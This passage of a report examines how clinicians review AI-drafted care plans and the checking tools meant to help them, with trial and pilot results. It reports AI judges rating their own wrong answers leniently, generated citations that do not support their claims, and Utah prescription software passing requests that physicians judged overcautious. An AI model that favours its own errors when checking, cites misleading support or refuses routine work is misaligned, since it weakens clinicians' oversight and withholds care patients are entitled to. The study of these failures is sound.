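Biro and colleagues suspected that their physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were sound. They wrote that automation complacency grows as a system becomes more reliable. If so, real reviewers may do worse than the experiments suggest, because experimenters plant errors more often than a good system would make them. The advice was wrong in half of the cases for the Pakistani trial's treatment group, in 12 of the last 40 mammograms and in four of the 18 patient messages. The best system in Wu and colleagues' test of consultation advice risked severe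 harm in 2.9% of cases, or about one in 34. A reviewer of drafts that good might read dozens of sound ones in a row.

The experiments with fixed error rates can't separate the effect of rarity from differences in the task. To test that effect, researchers would have to vary the error rate and keep everything else the same. Rare errors might also be more obvious if better models eliminate the subtle ones first, although nothing suggests that they do.

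Fluent writing is another common explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident, well-written text increases automation bias, but reports that none of the studies it found had tested this directly. The Columbia result gives some reason to doubt the explanation for physicians. Biro's misspelled drug name does too, because a typo is a visible flaw in the fluent text and most of the physicians left it in.

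Extra time helps reviewers only if they use it to check the item that is wrong. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far more than most reviewers could give a care plan, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. In an editorial on the biased imaging software, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Rohan Khera and colleagues wrote that the usual time pressures would probably compound such errors.

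Some items also take more work to check. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were far more likely to make accurate decisions with correct AI support, but were less accurate with incorrect support than with none.

A reviewer can confirm the heart failure patient's sodium limit in a moment, but checking her metformin requires both her chart and the drug label. If reviewers check the easy items and trust the rest, they will spend their effort where the plan is least likely to harm her.

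### Omissions in the experiments

*For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, supports the expectation that reviewers miss omissions more often than wrong statements, but the experimental evidence is less clear.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares the published detection rates. By its account, Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. With only four faulty drafts in total, however, the study could easily have missed a difference. The other human detection rates for omissions in the comparison are higher:

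| Who reviewed | What they had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians (Biro) | Omissions in replies to patients | About a quarter to a third |
| Clinicians with the source document alongside | Omissions in the reviewed text | 50.4% |
| Twelve radiologists | Missing words that the remaining text gives away | 61.8% on average |

The rates come from different tasks, so the table can't prove why they differ. They are consistent with people finding an omission more easily when something in front of them points to it. A missing word leaves a sentence that doesn't make sense. With the source document open, a clinician can check line by line that each fact is in the draft.

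Biro's physicians also had a clue to the omission. The message described the child's symptoms, and a physician who knew the signs of ketoacidosis could see that the reply didn't address them. In the heart failure patient's plan, the only clue to the missing blood test is the spironolactone order. The plan doesn't describe a problem, and her potassium is normal. Detection rates for omissions in messages may therefore overstate how often reviewers would catch this kind of omission.

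In Google's simulation, reviewers commonly added missing investigations or a more urgent level of care to the drafts, whoever had written them. The edits can't show how many necessary additions the reviewers overlooked.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) applied an automated error checker to AI drafts for 1,570 real patient messages. Clinicians had used 132 of the drafts and discarded 1,438. The used drafts had fewer errors (0.27 per draft, against 0.69 for the discarded ones). The differences were largest for faults visible on a quick read, such as an incomplete answer, another patient's data or the wrong name in the greeting.

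A few subtler faults were slightly more common in the drafts clinicians used, including missed escalation of care (by 1.1 percentage points) and missing instructions on when to seek help (by 0.4). These differences are too small to support a conclusion, since 1.1% of 132 drafts is between one and two messages. The evidence is stronger that clinicians removed many of the obvious errors by choosing between drafts. The study doesn't show whether they noticed each error or discarded the drafts for other reasons, such as tone.

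### The comparison with radiotherapy

Radiotherapy departments are a natural comparison because they routinely conduct formal plan reviews. Before treatment starts, a medical physicist who did not prepare the plan typically checks it against the doctor's prescription and the treatment machine's settings, often with a checklist. The physicist's only task during the review is to look for errors, whereas the physician signing a care plan is usually also trying to discharge a patient.

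Much of a radiotherapy check is comparing values that must agree, such as the prescribed dose and the dose in the plan. The reviewer of the heart failure plan can check the furosemide dose and the sodium limit the same way. But there is no prescription to compare the walking goal with, and CMS does not define which elements a care plan must contain. A radiotherapy checklist can prompt the physicist to check for omissions. A care plan reviewer would need a similar list for each drug, with "potassium and kidney function within a week" under spironolactone.

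For these reasons, a detection rate from radiotherapy would probably overstate how many errors care plan reviewers catch. Radiotherapy is more useful as an example of how to organise the work, with a second person, a fixed list, and time set aside for the check.

### From the simulation to the ward

Review could be better in practice than in experiments. In practice, a physician can telephone the patient or ask a colleague, and a pharmacist might question the metformin after the physician has signed. Physicians in an experiment also don't know the patients, whereas the care managers in the earlier study knew theirs. However, experiments could also overstate how well physicians review in practice, because participants know their work is being studied and aren't interrupted to see a deteriorating patient.

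Human review can remove a large share of errors that are easy to recognise. *For the record* cites a study in which review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A wrong starting dose of metformin would be harder to spot than a misheard word, which often looks wrong in its sentence.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. To look for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot, the researchers compared specialists' notes on patients who had first used it with notes on patients who had not. A classification program could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in any of five areas, including test ordering and treatment plans. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's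 content.

The similarity between the notes is weaker evidence about catching errors, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the specialists would have written anyway, or if they paid it little attention. These specialists also wrote their own notes, whereas a care plan reviewer starts with a finished draft and must act to stop it from taking effect.

Researchers can't ethically put a dangerous order into a real patient's plan to see whether the physician removes it. In real care, they can count only the errors that someone later finds, by having a second clinician check signed plans or by tracing an injury back to the draft. If a plan omits a potassium test and the patient isn't harmed, the error may never be counted.

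## Trials of tools that check the plan for the reviewer

Most of the physicians in Biro's experiment left known errors in AI-drafted messages, so developers have tried to give reviewers software that does some of the checking. Some tools link each statement in a draft to its source. Others check the statements against the patient's chart, or the plan's orders against guidelines and drug data. Researchers have mostly measured how well these tools agree with experts, and few have measured whether clinicians who use them sign safer plans.

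### Links from a statement to its source

A tool that adds links usually starts by running a search program that picks passages from guidelines or entries from the chart and numbers them. The model then receives this material, writes its answer and lists the numbers of the items it used, which appear on screen as links. CORA, the dermatology assistant that Chanda and colleagues tested, retrieves 50 candidate passages and uses a model to check whether they are sufficient. If they aren't, it searches again, up to twice. It then passes the ten best passages to the model that writes the answer.

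The answering model generates the passage numbers the same way it generates the rest of its text, so a link can lead to a real passage that doesn't support the statement.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Wu team that tested consultation advice, measured how often this happens in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* Their program, SourceCheckup, uses GPT-4 to write a question from a medical web page, and the system under test answers it with sources. GPT-4 then splits the answer into single statements and judges whether each source supports each statement. On a sample of 284 statement-source pairs, GPT-4's judgments matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

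Five systems answered 1,200 questions. Depending on the system, about 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that none of the cited sources supported. For systems without web access, only 40% to 70% of the links worked. GPT-4 with web search had working links, but about 30% of its statements lacked support. A statement counted as supported if any source cited in the answer supported it, so a reviewer who followed only the link beside a statement might have found less support.

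Those systems date from early 2024, and newer results are mixed. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, researchers could fully verify about 62% of the journal articles that one GPT-5.0 set-up cited, but only 36% of the books. Retrieval from a fixed library largely prevents invented references, but physicians judged that only 60.6% of the passages CORA cited from such a library supported its answers.

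*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three tests of a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. The misleading link described earlier, from the metformin order to the dosing section of the US label, would pass the first two and fail the third.

### Do links help clinicians catch errors?

Chanda and colleagues found that physicians usually abandoned a right answer when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one. But CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw at least one supporting passage, compared with 65.8% when they saw none. Physicians who give more weight to answers that seem well supported will therefore usually benefit, but they will be misled in the minority of cases where the support is only apparent.

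Earlier experiments that Chanda and colleagues cite suggest that trust can rise without any such information. In one, citations increased people's stated trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers chose the citations at random. In another, heat maps on medical images made radiologists quicker to defer to the software, whether its diagnosis was right or wrong. The participants in the first experiment were not experts, and the second did not involve text, so neither predicts how a physician would treat links in a care plan.

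No experiment described here has isolated the effect of links on error detection. To isolate it, researchers would have to test both right and wrong recommendations with supporting passages, contradicting passages, passages that are only on the same topic, and no passages. Chanda and colleagues propose this design and also suggest testing software that warns when its search found little, or that marks whether a passage proves the answer or only matches its subject.

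### Testing statements against the chart

A second kind of tool doesn't leave the comparison to the reviewer. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a program that checks text about a patient against the notes in the health record. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short statements and splits the patient's notes into short facts.
2. For each statement, a search program retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best set-ups.
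3. The language model labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts, and gives a reason.
4. The program reports the share of statements with each label.

In one example, an AI-written summary stated that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, staff had inserted it for a procedure. VeriFact labelled the statement "not supported" and gave this discrepancy as the reason. A reviewer could easily have missed the error, because the patient did have both septic shock and a breathing tube.

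The researchers tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from hospital summaries for 100 patients. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling the statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority view served as the reference. For AI-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the reference on 92.7% of whole sentences, while clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7%. For shorter, single-fact statements, the figures were 88.8% and 88.5%.

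Chung and colleagues think this suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician at fact-checking. The comparison favours the program because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's. An individual clinician would probably also agree with the majority more often than with a colleague. Most of the AI-written statements were supported, so a high overall figure is weak evidence of how well the program handles errors.

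Where at least one of the three clinicians had labelled an AI-written statement "not supported", agreement among the clinicians themselves was only 31% to 34%. That figure is low partly because it leaves out every statement that all three accepted. But agreement on the remaining statements was close to what chance would produce, so a reviewer should check a statement labelled "not supported" rather than assume the label is right.

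Another problem for this method is that much of a care plan consists of instructions. Chung and colleagues found that instructions about what to do next can't be labelled as supported or unsupported, because they don't assert anything about the patient. For example, VeriFact could test "the patient takes ramipril" but not "start metformin 500 mg twice a day".

VeriFact also did worse on summaries written by clinicians, because the clinicians knew things that were not in the notes. The same would happen if a reviewer improved the plan after talking to the patient. If the reviewer added the patient's wish to walk to her sister's house, VeriFact might label it "not addressed" even if the wish was genuine.

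Software can outperform specialists at finding plain contradictions within a document. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports a study in which researchers planted errors in simulated cancer discharge summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of them, while oncology specialists found 47.8% on average. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that a hospital could run on its own computers, found 35.6%, so a hospital that wants to keep patient data in-house can't assume that every local model is accurate enough. The researchers remained concerned about false positives.

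Results on ordinary notes are harder to interpret. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged text that a clinician would accept.

### Looking for what the draft leaves out

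VeriFact does not look for omissions, and asking a language model to do so works poorly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* used 500 pairs of visit notes built to differ by a single error. A second model read the transcript and scored both notes. On a measure where guessing gives 0.5, eight versions of this check reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note contained added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it lacked a fact. Neither rewording the question nor taking votes among several runs made the check usable for finding omissions.

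The researchers had more success when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but it still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version detected 24.6% of them and raised false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes. Another detected 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tried a related method with clinicians. CARE rates each source sentence for its importance and for whether the summary covers it, then highlights those that seem important but missing from the summary. It also highlights summary sentences that lack support. The developers set the thresholds using sample documents so that, on average, no more than a chosen share of omissions goes unhighlighted.

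Three clinicians did 75 reviews of AI-written summaries of consultations and hospital stays, using CARE's highlights in about half of the reviews. Without CARE, they found 50.4% of the omissions (the figure quoted earlier for clinicians with the source document alongside). With CARE, the clinician or the software pointed out 79.0%. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without CARE.

That second figure includes omissions that CARE highlighted but the clinician may have ignored. The clinicians' own detection rate rose only to 60.3%, which could be due to chance. An automated check of the edited summaries found similar reductions in omissions with and without CARE, and clinicians corrected unsupported sentences at similar rates whether or not CARE had highlighted them. The study shows that CARE displayed more omissions to clinicians, but gives little evidence that the final text was better.

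Long records are another difficulty. To meet its target on one hospital's discharge summaries, CARE had to highlight an average of 236 source sentences per patient, about two-thirds of the record, so it would save reviewers little reading.

Both methods can also detect an omission only if the omitted fact is in the source. If nobody on the ward mentioned a potassium test, neither method would flag its absence from the heart failure patient's plan.

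### Testing the plan against guidelines and drug data

To find that omission, a program needs rules for what should follow a spironolactone order. It would take the drugs and orders from the plan and her diagnoses and results from the chart, then check them against those rules. One rule might be that a patient who starts spironolactone needs a potassium test within a week. If the program finds the drug but no test order, it flags the omission.

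*Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* describes a program in which a language model checks a medical record against each item of a guideline-based checklist. The guidelines are kept separate from the model, so a hospital can replace an outdated guideline without retraining the model. The model was poor at suggesting which guideline applied, so the developers left that step to medical experts.

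### The CITE trial

UCSF's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of CITE (Clinical Inference Tethered to Evidence)* is the registration of a trial that tests such a checker on AI-generated care plans. CITE reads the finished plan and compares it with a fixed, versioned collection of medical evidence. It shows the clinician a flag for each hazard it finds, with a word-for-word quotation and a citation, and the clinician decides what to do. It looks for five kinds of hazard:

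- a drug that the patient's diagnosis or laboratory result rules out
- a drug that conflicts with an allergy
- a high-risk medicine that the plan has dropped
- a treatment that guidelines recommend for a current diagnosis and the plan omits
- a stated quantity that the evidence contradicts

Both faults in the heart failure patient's plan are borderline cases for this list. The US label advises against starting metformin at her eGFR but does not contraindicate it, so a strict version of the first rule would let the order through. CITE might also not flag the missing potassium test, because it is a test rather than a treatment and is needed because of a drug rather than a diagnosis.

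Waymark, a company whose network cares for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, is sponsoring the trial. The trial will randomly assign 240 primary care patients to three equal groups. In the first, clinicians work without AI. In the second, they receive a care plan generated by an AI model with safety instructions. In the third, they receive the same kind of plan with CITE added.

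The two main outcomes are CITE's accuracy and the burden on the clinician. Accuracy is measured against the judgement of clinicians who don't know which group a patient was in. Burden is measured as the number of flags per encounter and how often the clinician accepts them, compared with the group that has safety instructions alone.

The trial will also report how many hazards remain unresolved in each group, but only as a description, because it has too few patients to show a reduction. If 10% of plans in the second group still had a hazard and CITE halved that to 5%, the expected counts would be eight and four with 80 patients per group. The trial would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance, it would need roughly 430 patients per group.

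According to the registration, the main outcomes avoid this problem because they don't depend on a rare event. That is true of the number of flags but less true of sensitivity, the share of real hazards that CITE flags, because only plans with a hazard count towards it. If eight plans in the CITE group contained one hazard each and CITE flagged seven, its sensitivity would be 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to almost 100%. More hazards or repeat visits would narrow the interval.

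Waymark's *CITE*, a registry entry last updated on July 22, 2026, lists the trial as not yet recruiting, with planned dates of September 2026 to September 2027. No results appear to be public.

### The rule-based predecessor and ANCHOR

CITE replaces a general set of fixed rules that had null results in a completed trial. According to UCSF's registration, the rules raised roughly 30 or more flags per encounter, which would be almost four per item on an eight-item plan. Clinicians already override most medication alerts and may have dismissed these flags too, or the rules may have targeted the wrong hazards. The registration doesn't name the trial or give its figures, and no full report seems to have been published.

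A large rule library can produce that many flags even when each rule is precise. If a library held 3,000 rules and each fired wrongly in 1% of encounters, a clinician would see an average of 30 false flags per patient. CITE's developers hope to avoid this by flagging only hazards specific to the patient.

Waymark's *ANCHOR Validation Trial in High-Risk Multidisciplinary Care* registers a related trial, also with 240 patients in three groups. In the first group, physicians work alone. In the second, they receive recommendations from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in the third, they receive the same recommendations after ANCHOR has checked them. ANCHOR combines a library of 3,206 clinical rules with six specialised programs, including ones for drug interactions, laboratory results and citations.

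ANCHOR's main outcome is closer to what matters for patients than CITE's measure of sensitivity. Three physicians will read only the supervising physician's final decision, without knowing which trial group it came from, and look for four failures: not mentioning a dangerous diagnosis, underestimating urgency, recommending a drug the patient shouldn't have, and not escalating care when necessary. A correct flag that the supervising physician ignored would not improve ANCHOR's result, but it would still count as a detection in CITE.

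Waymark acknowledges that this trial is also too small to settle whether the checker works. It based the number of patients on what its network could handle in 12 weeks. In May 2026 Waymark planned to run the trial from July to December, but another registry listing shows it as recruiting since May 15. No results appear to be public. ANCHOR resembles CITE's unnamed predecessor in its rule library and sponsor, but the registrations don't connect the two, and the predecessor was already complete when ANCHOR was still listed as recruiting.

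### Why most flags can be false

An accurate checker can still raise mostly false flags, because sound items far outnumber faulty ones. The table assumes 1,000 care plan items and a checker that flags 90% of faulty items (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of sound items (its specificity).

| Faulty items | Faults flagged | Faults missed | Sound items flagged | Share of flags that are false |
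|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 49 | 73% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 50 | 85% |

If *p* is the proportion of faulty items, the general formula is:

false share = (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*) ÷ [(1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*) + sensitivity × *p*]

With 20 faulty items, raising the sensitivity to 100% would lower the share of flags that are false only from 73% to 71%, while raising the specificity to 99% would lower it to 35%. Developers therefore gain most by flagging fewer sound items, though a stricter threshold will usually miss more faults. If a hospital switches to a better drafting model, its plans will contain fewer errors, as in the lower rows of the table, so its reviewers will have less reason to believe each flag.

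*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* tested tools that look for urgent problems in text messages from Medicaid patients. Per 1,000 messages, one set-up raised 729 alerts and missed 12 hazards, with a sensitivity of 85.5%. These numbers imply about 83 hazards, of which the tool caught 71, so around 90% of the alerts were false. The researchers consider this set-up workable as a first screen before a clinician, but the clinician would still have to read almost three-quarters of the messages.

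CARE did better on hospital discharge summaries, where 8.5% of sentences lacked support. It highlighted 22.6% of all sentences, including 94.9% of the unsupported ones, so nearly two-thirds of its highlights were on supported sentences.

### Faults that the tools miss

The entries below compare the three kinds of aid using the heart failure patient's plan. They are an assessment based on how the tools work, not test results.

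| Fault | Source links | Check against the chart | Check against guidelines and drug data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin started at an eGFR of 38 | Help if the link leads to the kidney warning | Finds no factual statement to test | Flags it if a rule covers new starts from 30 to 45 |
| No potassium test | Have no line to attach to | Misses it unless a note mentions the test | Flags it if a rule covers monitoring |
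| A walking goal she never mentioned | Show no source | May label it "not addressed" | Has no rule to apply |
| Metformin wrongly recorded as a long-term medicine | Lead to the wrong entry | Treats the entry as true | Applies the looser rule for continuing the drug |

The last fault is the hardest to catch because the error is in the chart itself. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, including mistakes that someone has corrected in a newer note.

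### Checkers that share the drafter's errors

A checker is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to the drafter's. In the VeriFact study, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into statements and judged them. Chung and colleagues gave it different instructions for each task, but if the model misinterprets a term when writing a summary, it may make the same mistake when checking the summary.

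Language models seem to favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked medical answers written by the exact same model higher than other judges did. The researchers did not compare these rankings with physicians' rankings, so some of the favoured answers may have been better.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) addresses that objection with questions about medical images. Six models judged 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong, without being told which model had produced them. The researchers could then measure how much each model favoured its own right answers and, separately, its own wrong ones. They concluded that a model's general preference for its own output could not fully explain its leniency towards its own errors.

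Shared errors can also undermine how developers set up a checker. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to label the sample documents and the related GPT-5-mini to check new ones. They aimed to miss an unsupported sentence in no more than 15% of documents. When they gave the labels the same mistakes as the checker, the rate rose to 27% on hospital discharge summaries. They note that labels from clinicians would remove this dependence between the labels and the checker.

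A checker that shares the draft model's misunderstandings can miss many more errors than tests suggest. Suppose a draft model makes 20 errors and an independent checker would find 18 of them, or 90%. If the checker shares the misunderstanding behind ten of those errors, it would find none of those ten and nine of the others, for a real detection rate of 45%. A test on errors that researchers planted might still give 90%.

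A hospital can reduce the overlap by checking plans with another company's model or with fixed rules, such as kidney thresholds. Neither helps if the checker gets its data from the drafting software. Even a perfect metformin rule would approve the order if it were given the eGFR of 52 from the spring. The checker needs to fetch the latest result directly from the laboratory system and show the date of that result beside the flag.

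## How clinicians review AI output in deployed systems

A checking tool protects patients only if clinicians act on its flags in their daily work, and few studies have observed them doing so. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, only 5% of which used real patient data.

In two of the most detailed studies, from Kenya and Nigeria, the clinician wrote first and the software then responded to the clinician's decisions, as a medication alert does. Reviewing an AI draft reverses this order. Clinicians in these studies had formed a view of the patient before seeing the software's, so the share of advice they followed is a poor guide to how often reviewers would accept AI-generated care plans.

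### AI advice in 16 Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that ran from April to July 2025 at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who train for three years and treat patients without a physician present, to work with or without AI advice. The software used GPT-4o to read what the officer typed into the record. It automatically showed green for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for a critical concern. Officers could copy its suggestions into the record, change them or ignore them.

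The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. The researchers analysed 9,347 of the trial's 9,691 patients. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI advice and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was also consistent with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic accounted for 1,088 patients in the AI group but only 401 in the other group. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, so a smaller benefit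 remains possible.

Expert physicians reviewed 2,000 encounters, and the odds of a better rating for the written treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI as without it. Some of that gain may be in the writing, since officers could copy the software's text. The groups with and without AI did not differ in how often they used antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure.

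The experts also examined 1,000 encounters in which the software had shown a red alert:

| What the experts assessed | Result |
|---|---|
| The software's advice | 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate; 4.0% neutral; 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree |
| What the officer did | 19.5% followed it fully; 57.3% partly; 23.2% not at all |
| Whether the officer's decision was justified | 28.4% justified; 71.6% not |

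Officers followed the advice fully in 195 encounters, so at least 521 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from following it partly or not at all. At most 42 of those 521 could have involved advice that the experts considered unsafe. The most common error was therefore not fully following sound advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. Some officers may have had reasons they did not record, such as a patient refusing a test.

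The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. That could mean the advice was quick to use, or that officers spent little time on it.

These patients had little in common with the heart failure patient. The trial excluded planned wellness visits, 60% of the patients had a fever or infection, and only 1.5% were over 55. Penda also audits its clinicians' work regularly, which may have left less for the software to improve.

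### Care plans before and after AI feedback in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, examined care plans directly. At two clinics in Kano, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients between them and wrote plans with a diagnosis, tests, prescriptions and advice. A language model commented on each plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician examined and treated every patient separately, so neither version of the plan affected anyone's care. The physician then rated both versions without being told which was which.

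The health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of the plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. In 95% of encounters, they said the feedback had helped them provide better care.

The physicians saw little of this improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and that share fell by only 0.9 percentage points after feedback, a change that could be due to chance. The share of plans missing a medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38.3%, and the share missing care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41.1%. But the number of tests that the physicians considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

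Laboratory results provided a check that did not depend on opinion. After feedback, health workers removed 30 negative malaria tests and one positive one. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and one test in each group was positive.

The positive malaria test was lost when the health worker mistakenly deleted it from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The software had advised making sure the test was positive before treating. An edit log would show that the plan changed after AI advice, but an auditor would have to read both versions to see that the change went against that advice.

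Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic physicians to review the notes of 59 patients, chosen mostly because the on-site physician had seen serious harm or a large change between versions. By the academic physicians' ratings, feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 15.8 points, from 63.4%. By the ratings of the on-site physicians, who had met the same patients, the drop was 3.6 points, which may again be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians may have better understood the future risk, or the on-site physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep to treatment. Either way, an auditor who works only from the record may rate an AI-influenced plan more highly than someone who examined the patient would.

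The study also shows how well the health workers separated good advice from bad. The software made about 3.8 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed a third. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the recommendations by whether they would bring the plan closer to the physician's. Based on their averages, health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would bring it closer and 34% of those that would move it further away. This pattern resembles the invented Clinic B, whose reviewers overrode right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. However, the physician's plan is an imperfect standard, and the health workers knew that nobody would act on their plans.

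The health workers also reported very few of the software's errors. They filed reports in 0.5% of encounters, or about three in total, yet ten of the 18 who answered the exit question said the software had made errors. Anyone reporting an error had to write an explanation, and the researchers suspect this discouraged reports. A hospital that asks reviewers to flag bad drafts could get a similarly low count for the same reason.

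### Hospital summaries at Stanford

Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot on a 24-bed unit from August to October 2025, in which software drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays for their discharge papers. The drafts described past care more than they planned future care. Each morning, 11 physicians received an email with a draft for each of their patients, which they could use or ignore. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the software started from the admission history and the latest note, worked through the other notes in date order, and added citations.

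The physicians used AI text, with edits, in 219 of 384 discharges (57%). The published results do not include how much of the text they changed.

Physicians also rated 100 of the unedited drafts. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in 2. They saw no potential for harm in 88 drafts, potential for mild harm in 11 and likely moderate harm in 1. That draft reported a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished the treatment course and was taking the tablets to prevent an unrelated problem. Independent reviewers later decided it posed no risk.

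Only 12 of the 100 ratings were of drafts that physicians had not used, although they completed 165 discharges without AI text. If physicians discarded the worst drafts, the ratings make the software look safer than it was.

The researchers wrote that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review", but the count included only omissions that physicians noticed, so the 25% is best read as a minimum. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of another deployed summary tool, concludes that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations. Physicians often reported that a draft had left out the discharge plan for a stable chronic condition. For the heart failure patient, that condition could be her diabetes.

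The physicians believed they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but EHR time logs showed a saving of three minutes at best. Of the seven physicians with earlier data for comparison, five became faster and two slower, and the overall difference could be due to chance. The logs measured time spent in the discharge summary, so they may have missed time spent reading the draft in the email.

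Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, though the pilot had no comparison group. The researchers think revising a draft takes less mental effort than writing from nothing. Saving effort on typing is welcome, but clinicians could also be putting less effort into checking, and a burnout questionnaire can't distinguish the two.

April Liang, one of the physicians, found the drafts most helpful for complex patients she met shortly before they went home. Drafts for these patients are also the hardest for a physician to check from memory. One draft alerted her to anaemia that the patient's family doctor needed to know about.

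### Estimated editing at Dartmouth

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) tried to estimate how much editing an AI-drafted reply to a patient would need before any clinician used it. They started with 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians, used about 144,000 of these to train models, and built test sets of 100 to 300 messages each. A judging program compared each AI draft with a clinician's own reply and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete.

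The main score combines two measures:

- **Recall:** the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained
- **Precision:** the share of the draft that the clinician could keep

On 100 partly synthetic messages, the best commercial set-up, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 43% recall and 20% precision. Its combined score was 0.26, which the researchers interpret as 26% less editing than writing the reply from scratch.

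They then treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician and got a score of 0.24. Clinicians would therefore rewrite a colleague's message about as much as the best AI draft. Many edits must reflect preference, so a heavily edited draft is not necessarily bad. Some clinicians, for example, thought backup instructions burdened patients more than they helped.

A more important difference is that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special prompts or training did so in 2%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The draft suggested that the drug might require a change in diet. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A count of changed words would give this one-sentence edit less weight than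 a rewritten greeting.

Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. Nobody at Dartmouth has yet measured real editing time, because the hospital did not use the models for live messages. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians thought that drafts from two systems managed by their own institution would need less editing than those from Epic, the electronic health record vendor. That result also comes from clinicians' judgement of drafts for 51 messages, not from logged edits.

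### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, physicians review one AI decision at a time. Since January 2026, software from the company Doctronic has assessed requests to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

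Utah designed the pilot to move from full review towards autonomy. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, after which the software would renew prescriptions in that class on its own. About three months after launch, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request, according to the status page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy).

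TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months as percentages. Per 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| Software's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65, wanting more information, such as laboratory results |
| Pass to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87, considering it overcautious |

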